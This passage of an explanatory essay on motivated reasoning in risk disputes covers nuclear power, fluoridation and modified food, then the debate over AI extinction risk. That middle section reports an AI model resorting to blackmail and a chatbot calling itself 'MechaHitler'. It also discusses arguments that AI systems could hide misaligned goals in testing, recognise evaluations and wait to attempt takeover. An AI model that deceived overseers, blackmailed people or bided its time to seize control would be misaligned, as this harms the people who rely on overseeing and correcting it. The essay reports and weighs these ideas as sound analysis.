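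The researchers had also measured people's cultural outlook. It made little difference to the answers of those who had read nothing, but it divided those who had read the same balanced paragraphs. Among these readers, people who valued free enterprise and established authority tended to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, while people who valued equality and collective responsibility tended to think the opposite.

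This seems to conflict with Guess and Coppock's finding that evidence about the death penalty moved people of different opinions in the same direction. But they could measure each study's effect separately, whereas Kahan's readers received an argument for each side at once and could give more weight to the one they found more plausible. Someone who thinks companies often hide dangers has a reason to take a paragraph about risks seriously. So Kahan's experiment shows that balanced information can divide people, but not that they divided because they wanted to agree with their group.

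There was also no right answer to compare them with, because tiny particles in sunscreen and long carbon fibres have little in common except their size. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic after it caused tumours in rodents. People who worried about nanotechnology in 2009 were right to worry about at least one product, but that gave them no reason to fear all the others.

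### Liking a technology

One psychological explanation for how people form opinions about risks they know little about is the affect heuristic, in which they judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their general feeling about it. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who thought a technology was more beneficial also tended to think it less risky, and that this depended on how favourably they felt about it. This pattern is odd, because being useful doesn't make a technology safe. If anything, the dangerous technologies that stay in use tend to be very useful, because people give up the rest.

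A second study, which Melissa Finucane led in 2000 with Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson, tested whether changing people's feeling about a technology would change their judgements of both its risk and its benefit. The researchers gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who learned that nuclear power was very beneficial, for example, tended to lower their estimate of its risk, although they had learned nothing about the risk. In another part of the study, the link between the two judgements became stronger when people were under time pressure, as one would expect if people fall back on a feeling when they can't stop to think.

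The inference from benefit to safety can be reasonable. A resident might think that engineers take more care over a plant that a whole region depends on. But if Ben becomes more confident in the reactor's safety because he hears that it will cut electricity bills, he needs a reason like this to connect the two, since cheap electricity could also mean that the builders saved money on safety.

A feeling can also hide a trade-off. If supporters think the plant has large benefits and small risks, and opponents think the reverse, neither group has to ask how much risk it would accept for a given benefit.

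### Modified food

Genetically modified crops have been on sale since the 1990s, and their supporters have been mostly right that the food is safe to eat. The US National Academies reached that conclusion in 2016 about the crops then on sale, after comparing disease patterns in North America, where people had eaten them for twenty years, with those in Western Europe, where people mostly had not.

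In 2019 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that the more extreme people's opposition to modified food was, the less they knew about science and genetics and the more they thought they knew about modified food. They had asked a representative sample of American adults to rate their own understanding and to answer true-or-false questions, such as whether ordinary tomatoes contain genes. They found similar results in France and Germany and for attitudes to gene therapy, but not for climate change.

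Supporters of modified food often quote this study. It is useful because it suggests that extreme opponents who feel well informed may not realize they need to learn more, so offering them a leaflet may not work. But the result is an average, so it doesn't show whether a particular opponent's argument is good. Many supporters couldn't explain how modification works either, though their opinion may still be well founded if they trust scientists who can.

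The test also missed objections that don't depend on genetics. A farmer may object to patented seeds that she can't legally save and replant, and a shopper may want labels so that he can choose. In a 2016 survey by Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin, about 70% of American opponents said they would oppose modified food whatever its risks and benefits. They may have been ignoring evidence, or they may have held a moral position like a vegetarian's, which a quiz about animal biology wouldn't refute.

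Some popular arguments for modified food are weak. Supporters rightly say that farmers have altered crops for thousands of years, but conventional breeding can also produce dangerous food. The Lenape potato, which American breeders developed in the 1960s without genetic engineering, was withdrawn from sale because it contained too much of a natural poison. Supporters also say that people have eaten trillions of modified meals without a documented case of harm, but American shoppers usually didn't know which meals were modified, so doctors would have struggled to document a slow or subtle harm. The comparison between continents is a better argument for the same conclusion.

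Critics of modified crops were right about weeds, even if they were wrong about food safety. Many modified crops can survive the weedkiller glyphosate, which lets farmers spray whole fields. Critics warned that weeds would evolve resistance to glyphosate. In 1997 scientists at Monsanto, which sold both the weedkiller and the crops, argued that this was unlikely. Resistant horseweed turned up in Delaware fields in 2000, and many other weed species have since become resistant.

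### The symmetry rule

Most social scientists who studied fluoridation took its value for granted and asked only why people opposed it, blaming poor education, alienation or confusion. In 1976 the sociologist David Bloor proposed that researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, a rule that became known as the symmetry principle. If friends, careers and politics help to explain why Exner opposed fluoridation, a researcher should also ask how they affected the Public Health Service.

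The four disputes give Bloor's rule some support. Supporters of nuclear power learned their views from colleagues just as opponents did. But critics, including the philosopher Larry Laudan, objected that it matters whether someone believes a thing for good reasons. A person who checked the evidence may need a different explanation from one who copied a friend. Those who follow the rule can reply that a habit of checking evidence also has social causes, such as training. They set aside who is right while they study why people believe things. That is useful for a historian, but the people at the town's meeting can't ignore who is right, because they have to decide whether to build the plant.

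Another objection is that the rule isn't neutral in practice. *Captives of Controversy* (Scott, Richards and Martin, 1990) describes what happened when each author studied a live dispute. Brian Martin interviewed 11 leading supporters of fluoridation and 6 leading opponents in Australia and sent them a draft paper. Five opponents sent comments. Only two supporters responded, and both asked to have nothing to do with it. Opponents circulated his papers because the papers were useful to their cause. Evelleen Richards studied a dispute over vitamin C as a cancer treatment. Advocates of the treatment gave her an office and open files, while critics mostly kept their distance. She ended up taking part in the dispute.

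Scott and her co-authors conclude that even-handed analysis almost always helps the side with less scientific standing, and that neutrality is a myth. They base the first claim on three cases of their own and a few similar ones, but the effect is easy to explain. If earlier researchers have examined only the opponents' motives, examining the supporters' motives as well will look like an attack on the supporters.

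The second claim doesn't follow. An accountant who finds errors in two firms' books isn't biased just because the firm that everybody already distrusted gains more from the news. The interviews raise a more serious worry, because Martin and Richards received far more material from one side. They could have made mistakes in its favour or, as Richards notes, exposed its motives more than the other side's.

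### False balance

Even-handed treatment can mislead people by making two sides look equally well supported when they aren't. In a well-known 2004 study, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined a large sample of articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. In just over half of them, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it. This hid from readers that most climate scientists held the first view.

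Experts may refuse to debate their opponents. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, by Mazur, Marino and Becker, describes how Mazur tried in the 1970s to arrange an exchange between scientists who disagreed about the health effects of power lines, as a trial run for a proposed "science court". The scientists who thought the lines safe helped to criticize the other side's claims but would not debate them. One feared that a debate "may impute scientific credence" to arguments that didn't deserve it. The worry is fair, but people with weak arguments also have an incentive to voice it.

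Journalists and officials can avoid false balance without going back to dismissing one side as cranks if they judge each claim separately. Opponents of fluoridation have said that it causes cancer, that high fluoride exposure lowers children's IQ, and that fluoridated American tap water lowers it too. The cancer claim rested on a comparison that did not adjust for age, and expert panels found no credible evidence for it. The claim about high exposure has moderate support. The claim about American tap water is unproven, and the best American data so far count against it. A newspaper that gave opponents equal time on all three claims would mislead readers about cancer, while one that ignored opponents altogether would have missed the finding about high exposure.

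## How does motivated reasoning show in the dispute over AI risk?

The argument over whether an AI far more capable than people would destroy humanity rests on theory, comparisons and forecasts, because nobody can yet observe what happens after people build one. This makes it easy for people on every side to believe what they would like to believe. The disputes over reactors and fluoride were easier to check, since researchers could eventually count cancers and test children.

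### Three camps

Some people think advanced AI may kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Others want companies to develop it faster, and still others think companies oversell what it can do. These groups overlap. For example, in 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies continued to develop AI.

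The worried camp's best argument is that testing may not reveal an AI's goals. Developers train an AI by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, but several different goals could produce the same good behaviour while the AI is too weak to get away with anything else. The difference would show only once the AI was strong enough to get its way, and by then nobody could correct the mistake. An AI that wanted something else and was able to win would be dangerous even if it didn't hate people.

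Members of this camp also use weaker arguments. In an interview that Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyse in *Why They Disagree*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares keeping control for ever of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to building a perpetual motion machine. Perpetual motion would break a known law of physics, but no known law forbids permanent control of a superintelligence. He is right that nobody can guarantee a superintelligence's safety for ever, but nobody can guarantee a dam's either, and engineers can still tell a safe dam from a dangerous one.

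Some people who worry about AI expect humans to lose control slowly, as companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The decades of opposition to nuclear reactors and fluoridated water suggest that this is unrealistic.

People who want faster development point out that if AI speeds up medicine, a ten-year pause would let people die whom the new treatments would have saved. They answer the worry about testing by noting that cars and aircraft became safer because engineers built one version after another and fixed what went wrong. They argue that AI will probably pass through many levels of power before any system could overpower humanity, so developers can find problems while these are still small.

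A worse argument for the same conclusion is that humanity has always coped. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, used a version of it when he said that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. But nobody could look back on a technology that had killed everyone, so humanity's survival so far is even weaker evidence of safety than Ben's eleven quiet years.

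The camp that thinks AI is oversold can point out that the companies selling it also publish much of the evidence for its abilities. A high test score doesn't show that a system can do a job, so it makes sense to look for the effects in companies' output and profits. Some members of this camp argue instead from silly mistakes. If a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, they conclude that it can't do serious mathematics. That would be a fair inference about a person, because people who can do hard mathematics can nearly always count. But AI systems have a different mix of abilities, and can fail at tasks a child can do while solving problems that professors can't.

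Each camp can name motives for the others:

| Camp | Money | Status and identity | Hope and fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about extinction | Donations that depend on alarm | Being among the few who saw it coming | Fear of change |
| Wants faster development | Shares in AI companies | Being the one who builds it | Hope of cures for themselves and their families |
| Thinks AI is oversold | Jobs that AI threatens | Being the one who wasn't fooled | Fear that their skills will lose their value |

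Some of these accusations are surely true of some people. But every camp faces every kind of accusation, so an observer can't work out which camp is right by looking for the one without motives.

### A book and its critics

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI built with anything like current methods would have goals very different from human ones and, once it was more powerful than people, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. Both work at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

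Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers stories in place of evidence. They founded Mechanize, a company that hopes to eventually enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy. In the chapter on the book's main claim, they found about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company and almost no empirical research. This criticism is fair, and readers who share the book's conclusion could easily miss it. S.K. defends the book point by point in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* but calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk.

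The two sides handle evidence from existing AI systems in opposite ways. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little about its goals, because developers trained it until it behaved that way. Yet they list six kinds of bad behaviour, such as an Anthropic model resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and say their theory predicts exactly this. Barnett and colleagues count millions of ordinary, friendly conversations as direct evidence against the theory, and describe the bad behaviour as rare and "distinctly human".

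Some of this unequal treatment is reasonable, because misbehaviour that developers tried to prevent is more informative than good behaviour they trained into the system. But such misbehaviour mainly shows that training is unreliable. It doesn't show that an AI's goals are alien, and Barnett and colleagues are right that antisemitism is a human failing.

Their own argument about friendliness is weaker. They say that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but that this is implausible without specific evidence. It is implausible because everyone has met thousands of people and hardly any poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with powerful AI systems, and those systems, unlike the colleague, are trained to seem nice.

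The two sides can agree about how chatbots behave and still disagree about how a chatbot with bad goals would behave. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that training gives chatbots good goals. She would expect chatbots to be as friendly as today's 95% of the time if it does, and 85% of the time if it gives them bad goals that they can't yet act on. The likelihood ratio, 95 to 85, is about 1.12, so their friendliness raises her estimate only to 53%. If she instead thinks that bad goals would usually have shown by now, and lowers the 85% to 30%, the ratio becomes 3.2 and her estimate rises to 76%. No number of friendly conversations can settle whether 85% or 30% is closer to the truth.

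The argument may not need alien goals. Tristan Katz called them a red herring in a comment on the essay at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI. Katz wrote that a superintelligent human could also be a disaster by wanting something different from everyone else. Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, answered that this was a new argument and not a stronger version of the one in the book. Both points seem right. Barnett and colleagues are entitled to criticize what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, but a successful criticism of the book doesn't refute everyone who worries about AI.

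The book also compares training to evolution. Nobody watching natural selection could have predicted that humans would love ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in a similar position. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only an animal's genes, while most of what a brain holds comes from learning. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI, adjusts every connection in its network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, and that a child taught that lending money at interest is immoral will very probably grow up believing it.

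This weakens the comparison with evolution, but it doesn't show that developers get the goals they want. As a commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out, developers choose a simple scoring rule and let the procedure make the changes. They can alter every connection, but they mostly don't know what each one does. S.K. instead responds to the example of the child, objecting that people raised to condemn extramarital sex often have it anyway. That is a good reply, but S.K. supports it with Theodore Dreiser's novel *An American Tragedy*, which is poor evidence even though Dreiser based it on a real case.

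The most important disagreement is about whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers get one try, because the first AI able to kill everyone must not want to. Barnett and colleagues reply that there are many stages between helpless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. S.K. objects that the leading AI systems can probably tell when someone is testing them, and that an AI has no reason to attempt a takeover until it could succeed. If so, the middle stages might look safe whether or not the final one was. Developers would get a warning only if an AI acted recklessly instead of waiting, and neither the book nor the essay has evidence about which it would do.

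Barnett and colleagues conclude that the theory is unfalsifiable, since its defenders say it fits whatever today's AI systems do. They are right that such a theory can't justify the near-certainty expressed in the book's title, but an untestable warning can still be true. If neither side's theory makes distinctive predictions about the years before a superintelligence, those years can't confirm the optimistic theory either.

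### Who profits?

When *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* reached the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, much of the discussion was about money. Nick Laing wrote that the arguments were reasonable, but that it was hard to trust people whose business was speeding up AI. Bouchard replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. If they announced that the risk was very low, the donations would probably stop.

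Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, thought the comparison was unfair because safety researchers at OpenAI started on salaries of $310,000 to $460,000 plus shares, while Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Others pointed out that Soares had worked as an engineer at Microsoft and Google and could earn more by going back to industry.

Barnett agreed that he had more to gain than Yudkowsky, and thought it very unlikely that money had much influence on Yudkowsky's views. But he said he had argued against AI pauses since at least 2023, well before he thought of starting a company. If so, the company can't explain how he first came to his opinion, though it could still affect how he has read the evidence since. Another commenter, Nick K., similarly said that Barnett's history is a better answer to a charge of lying than to one of self-deception.

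Yudkowsky replied that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he decided that making AI safe might be a problem in itself, though the institute's main backer had been paying for it to build AI as fast as possible. In the early 2020s he concluded that technical work would not solve the problem in time, and the institute turned mostly to warning the public. These changes are good evidence that he can change his mind even when he has something to lose. But he became more worried both times, so they are weaker evidence that he could become less worried.

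Bouchard also described a common accusation from people who think AI is oversold, that AI companies exaggerate its dangers to make it sound powerful and raise their own value. Bouchard thought it silly to call the warnings a deliberate lie, but thought that people at AI companies might well be biased towards talking about doom. Such a bias would only be a reason to discount their word, and would not weaken someone else's argument about the same danger.

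Barnett himself thought that friends and colleagues influence opinions about AI far more than money does. This agrees with what Mazur found among the leaders of the movement against nuclear power. On this view, a researcher who lives on a modest grant among people who all expect doom is still under pressure.

Bouchard, who had asked for the essay to be posted, regretted in early February that only one comment had addressed its substance. Laing had granted that the arguments were reasonable, so discussing the founders' motives did little to help readers decide whether the essay was right.

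### What the podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues studied where arguments about AI risk diverge. They collected what guests said about the risks and effects of AI in episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026. They then used AI models to break these statements into conclusions and the premises behind them. DeepSeek and Claude each did every step independently, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and decided the final version, which contained 1,943 conclusions. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them.

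The models sorted the premises into five kinds and added premises that a speaker had clearly relied on without stating. There were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about the risk of human extinction. The models compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

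| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Many good AIs could contain a bad one. | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI will improve gradually. | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | Countermeasures have followed past breakthroughs. | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction would be unacceptable. | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers mostly used facts to support their views, but they disagreed mostly about forecasts and what causes what, and only a little about definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both think extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can currently do. They differ over whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Arguments about jobs were similar, with forecasts making up nearly half of the root disagreements. Arguments about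 AI companions were more about values and definitions, though there were too few to be sure. A months-long joint project between AI sceptics and people worried about AI also traced their dispute more to forecasts and causes than to morals.

Koçak and colleagues make no claim about motives, and their result doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. Their method counts a disagreement about facts only when two speakers make incompatible claims, so it would find none if optimists mentioned only reassuring facts and pessimists only frightening ones, all of them true. Kunda thought motivated reasoning works this way, by influencing which facts come to mind.

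The sample is also limited, because podcast guests are mostly scientists, entrepreneurs and writers who enjoy explaining themselves, and people who think AI is oversold may have less reason to spend three hours discussing it.

### Small biases, many stages

Seth Herd, a former bias researcher, argues in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that laboratory results understate bias. An experiment usually measures one step, such as how highly people rate a study, and finds a difference of perhaps 10%. But someone forming an opinion about AI chooses how to frame the question, selects evidence, evaluates it and later remembers some of it. They also rely on other people who have done the same. If every step is slightly biased towards the same conclusion, the total bias could be large.

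Herd illustrates this with the figures below. Each is the factor by which a bias multiplies someone's odds in favour of the view they already lean towards. The first column is for a scientist who takes care to read both sides, and the second is for a typical participant in a psychology experiment.

| Step | Careful scientist | Typical participant |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.25 | 1.25 |
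| Selecting evidence | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Same four steps, through trusted people | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| All multiplied together | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| After allowing for biases that don't all agree | 2.3 | 6.6 |

According to Herd, if fair treatment of the evidence would leave someone at 50%, a very careful thinker would reach 58%, the careful scientist about 70%, the typical participant about 87%, and a strongly motivated person in an echo chamber about 98%.

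These figures are guesses. The ones for selecting, evaluating and remembering start from experiments, but Herd found no usable research on framing and mostly guessed at the influence of other people. Turning the experimental results into multipliers is also doubtful, because the effect of a bias depends on how much evidence there is. Suppose each study should double the odds of the conclusion it supports, and someone gives the studies that favor their side 12% more weight, so that each multiplies the odds by 2^1.12, or about 2.17. The bias then multiplies the final odds by 1.09 if there is one study on each side, and by 2.3 if there are ten. Herd's figure of 1.12 could therefore be much too small for someone who has read widely.

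The general idea is still plausible, and it applies to every camp. Herd concludes that nearly everyone in the dispute is too confident, because motives push different people in different directions. Some look forward to a bright future, and others take pride in being "willing to look doom in the face".

Trusting other experts can add to the problem. Suppose two AI researchers each raise their estimate of the danger because they respect the other's opinion, and each then treats the other's higher figure as new evidence. They become more confident without learning anything about AI. Herd suggests that people state two figures, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that accounts for other people's opinions, so that nobody counts the same opinion twice.

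### Six steps or three conditions

Framing is the step about which Herd has least evidence, but it may matter a lot. Herd compares two estimates of the risk from AI, both published in 2022 by people who had thought carefully about it. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for a catastrophe:

1. People develop advanced AI.
2. They give it dangerous levels of power.
3. It has the wrong goals.
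4. Nobody corrects this.
5. It seeks power.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. His argument for a low risk is conjunctive, because disaster needs every step. Soares listed three things that must all go right: the state of the world must allow people to use AI well, someone must solve the technical problem of making it safe, and the organizations that build it must choose to use it well. He thought each unlikely and put the chance of disaster above 90%. His argument for a high risk is disjunctive, because any one failure is enough to cause disaster.

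Suppose someone with no strong opinion tries both methods. She gives each of the six steps on Carlsmith's list a 60% chance, slightly more likely than not, so the chance of disaster is 0.6^6, or about 5%. She gives each of the three conditions on Soares's list a 40% chance, slightly less likely than not, so the chance of success is 0.4^3, or about 6%, and the chance of disaster is about 94%. At least one of these totals must be badly wrong, even though none of her individual estimates was extreme.

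Part of her mistake was judging each item separately. The probability of each step should assume that all the earlier ones have happened. A world where nobody corrects an AI with the wrong goals is probably one where the later steps are likely too. If she keeps 60% for the first step and gives each later one 90%, the chance of disaster is 0.6 × 0.9^5, or about 35%. The same applies to success, since a society sensible enough to use AI well is more likely to run its AI companies well. If she keeps 40% for the first condition and gives each of the others 80%, the chance of success is about 26%, which leaves a 74% chance of disaster.

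Her two answers are now 35% and 74%, much closer than 5% and 94% but still far apart. She could then ask whether disaster might happen by a route that isn't on Carlsmith's list, or whether people might survive without meeting all of Soares's conditions. Herd got the two framings to agree on a single estimate, but says it took work. Someone who hopes for a particular answer can stop after the first method, and nothing they have done will look like cheating.

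### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares gave a talk about the book at Harvard University, followed by a discussion with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and questions from the audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

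The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which was only one step up among the seven ranges people could choose from. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. The 15 who had heard only a little about the topic moved most, by 12 points on average. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none moved up and 2 moved down.

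These people were unusual even before Soares spoke. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the median answer was already around 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, though that question didn't ask them to assume that companies would develop AI unimpeded. About 180 people came to the event, so the 89 were about half of the audience. Forty answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced.

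Kestin and Soares suggest that people genuinely updated their beliefs, since those whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. But people also become more confident after hearing one side presented well. Soares both co-wrote the study and gave the talk, and nobody repeated the event with Barnett as the speaker. If Barnett had lowered a similar audience's estimates by 6 points, the experiment would mainly have measured the effect of an hour with a good speaker.

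### Being right and reasoning well

We can now check some of the camps' claims about AI's abilities against evidence. Kestin and Soares point out that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, over a decade earlier than forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected in 2021. They also cite a 2026 paper in which AI made a new contribution to theoretical physics. These results count against people who concluded from a chatbot's silly mistakes that it couldn't do serious mathematics.

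High test scores don't refute the better argument of the people who think AI is oversold, which is that scoring well on a test isn't the same as doing a job. Only evidence about what companies get done with AI can test that argument.

The mathematics is also little evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, because people who fear AI and people who want it developed faster both expected its abilities to grow quickly.

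The result alone also doesn't show who reasoned well. Imagine three people discussing in 2021 whether AI will reach the winning standard at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. Hana says that AI only rearranges text it has seen, so it can never solve a new problem. Ivo says that AI still gets most ordinary school competition problems wrong, so he gives it a 3% chance. Jun says that it will certainly happen, because an AI company's chief executive has hinted at it.

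Only Jun was right, but Ivo had the best argument. He used the record available to him and allowed that the result might surprise him. Hana's argument was bad even before anyone knew the result, because how an AI learned doesn't determine what it can produce. If the same executive had hinted that AI would replace every teacher by 2025, Jun would have been just as certain of that.

Ivo should still learn from his mistake. A 3% chance comes up occasionally, but if AI also beats his forecasts in other subjects, he has probably misjudged how fast it is improving. Counting each surprise as a separate failure of judgement would be wrong, since one mistake about the speed of progress could explain them all.

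How people react to a disappointing result can reveal more about their reasoning than their prediction did. After AI does well at mathematics, a doubter might say that mathematics was always going to be easy for computers. An enthusiast who predicted a boom in productivity, and didn't get one, might say that official statistics miss most of what AI does. Either could be correct. But if they never said so before the results came in, it is reasonable to suspect they looked for an explanation that let them keep their opinion.

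## How can one person judge the reasoning behind a view they dislike?

Kira runs a bakery in the town and supports the nuclear plant. She has read about the experiments on bias and wants to judge Clara's case against the plant fairly, but just telling herself to be objective seems to do very little.

In their experiments on gun control and affirmative action, Taber and Lodge told participants to set their feelings aside and be objective. According to Herd's essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, the people with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly attacking them. They had more than six hostile thoughts about each opposing argument and, on average, about half a thought that strengthened it.

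### Warnings and lessons

Warning people about bias doesn't help if they think the warning applies to someone else, and some people don't think bias is always bad. *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants agreed that a newlywed's evidence pointed to a high chance of divorce, but thought he was more justified in believing that the chance was zero. People also tend to approve of giving friends the benefit of the doubt even when the evidence is against them. A resident who thinks she owes her neighbours that kind of loyalty may not want to be objective about what they say.

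Learning about biases can make people's judgment worse if they apply the lesson only to views they dislike. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% sure, they are right only about 70% of the time. When he hastily added that she should apply this to herself too, and not just to things she disagreed with, she told him it was great and that she was going to use it all the time.

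Kira could do the same with a list of biases. She might call Dev's story about the woman with cancer an anecdote and Clara's list of late reactors cherry-picking, but never check what Ben says against the list. Yudkowsky supports his warning partly with Taber and Lodge's finding that the most knowledgeable people were the most biased. But larger studies found that numerical skill doesn't increase bias, so it isn't clear how often learning about biases makes people reason worse.

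Training that includes practice works better. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge gave 290 graduate students a single session on confirmation bias, either before or after they worked on a business case. Nobody told them that the two were connected. The students trained beforehand were 19% less likely to choose the worse solution that confirmed their first hypothesis.

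A course in reasoning may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compared students who spent a semester learning rules of reasoning and practising where to apply them with students in other philosophy classes. The trained students were less biased on every rule except the one about the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. On the other rules, the average trained student did better than nearly four in five untrained students, and the benefit lasted up to 16 months.

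Neither study tested whether training makes people fairer to a political opponent, and Cusimano and Lombrozo note that lessons in reasoning rarely carry over to new topics. Kira may do better with exact steps for judging Clara's argument.

### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments with 150 people in total. In one, participants read studies of the death penalty. The researchers told some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. The second instruction reduced bias more. It also worked better in the other experiment, which was about how people test their first impressions of someone's personality.

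Suppose Clara cites a report on the cost of reactors, and Kira's first thought is that an anti-nuclear group paid for it. Kira can check whether she is being fair by remembering what she did when she last read a report that the nuclear industry had paid for and that found reactors cheap. This is a better test than asking herself whether she would object to such a report, because it's easy to say yes when nobody can check. If she quoted the report to her customers, its funding didn't stop her from using it.

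The evidence for considering the opposite has weakened since 1984. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) compared it with teaching people about bias and appealing to social norms. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. None of the three techniques clearly reduced people's tendency to rate evidence higher when it suited them. The appeal to social norms made people less likely to read only their own side, but there was little sign that the other two did. Considering the opposite has better support for other problems, such as overconfidence and the influence of an arbitrary starting number on an estimate.

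The method can also backfire if people overdo it. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to list many ways a past event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the outcome had been inevitable. Listing ten was harder than listing two, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few such ways existed. If Kira tries to think of ten reasons why Clara might be right and gets stuck at four, she may wrongly conclude that Clara's case is weak.

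People find it easier to see flaws in an argument when they think someone else made it. *Come Now, Let Us Reason Together* (Dacey, 2020) describes an experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues in which participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. The researchers then showed them some of their own arguments as if another participant had written them. Those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own arguments more than half the time, and rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. Kira can't fool herself in this way, but she could write down her reasons for supporting the plant and reread them a month later, or imagine Clara giving them.

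She could also decide, before reading anything, to argue Clara's side. In one older experiment, people who expected to defend their own position accepted the arguments for it and rejected most of the others. Those who expected to defend the opposing position accepted nearly equal numbers of arguments from each side.

### Judging the method before the result

Kira can also mark a study before she knows what it found. She asks a friend to copy out the method without the results, writes down a mark and any weaknesses, and only then reads the rest. Having the mark in writing makes it harder for her to find new faults when the result annoys her. Celniker and Ditto's experiments support this method, because people rated studies in line with what they wanted only once they knew the results.

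For example, the friend might give her a 2008 study by Peter Kaatsch and colleagues. They compared nearly 600 German children under five who had leukaemia with almost 1,800 similar children who didn't, and measured how far each had lived from the nearest of 16 nuclear plants. Kira gives it 8 out of 10. Her main worry is that few children live very close to a plant, so the result may depend on a small number of cases.

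Then she learns that children who lived within 5 kilometres of a plant had about twice the odds of leukaemia. Like Erin, she should leave her mark for the method unchanged, though she is tempted to lower it from 8 to 5. She can still doubt that radiation caused the extra cases, and she can write down her reasons separately. Only 37 of the children with leukaemia lived that close, and standard estimates suggest that the plants released far too little radiation to explain the difference.

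This technique is hard to use in everyday life because people usually hear about a study from a headline that gives its result. A description of the study may also reveal the result, for example by naming an organization that always finds the same thing. And most of the arguments at the town's meeting aren't studies, so they have no separate method to judge.

### Charity and steelmen

Under the principle of charity, if someone's words allow several readings, a listener should choose the one that makes the argument most reasonable. If Clara says that reactors always open late, she probably means that they nearly always do. Kira should answer that claim, rather than refute the literal one by pointing to a reactor that opened on time.

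A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing argument that one can build, so it can go beyond anything the opponent meant. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed restating an opponent's view so well that the opponent could reply, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."

Kira can steelman Dev's argument by replacing his example of the woman he knows with the German study of childhood leukaemia. This is useful if she wants to know whether the plant is dangerous, because answering only weak arguments won't show her whether there are strong ones. Few researchers have tested how restating an opponent's view well affects a debate.

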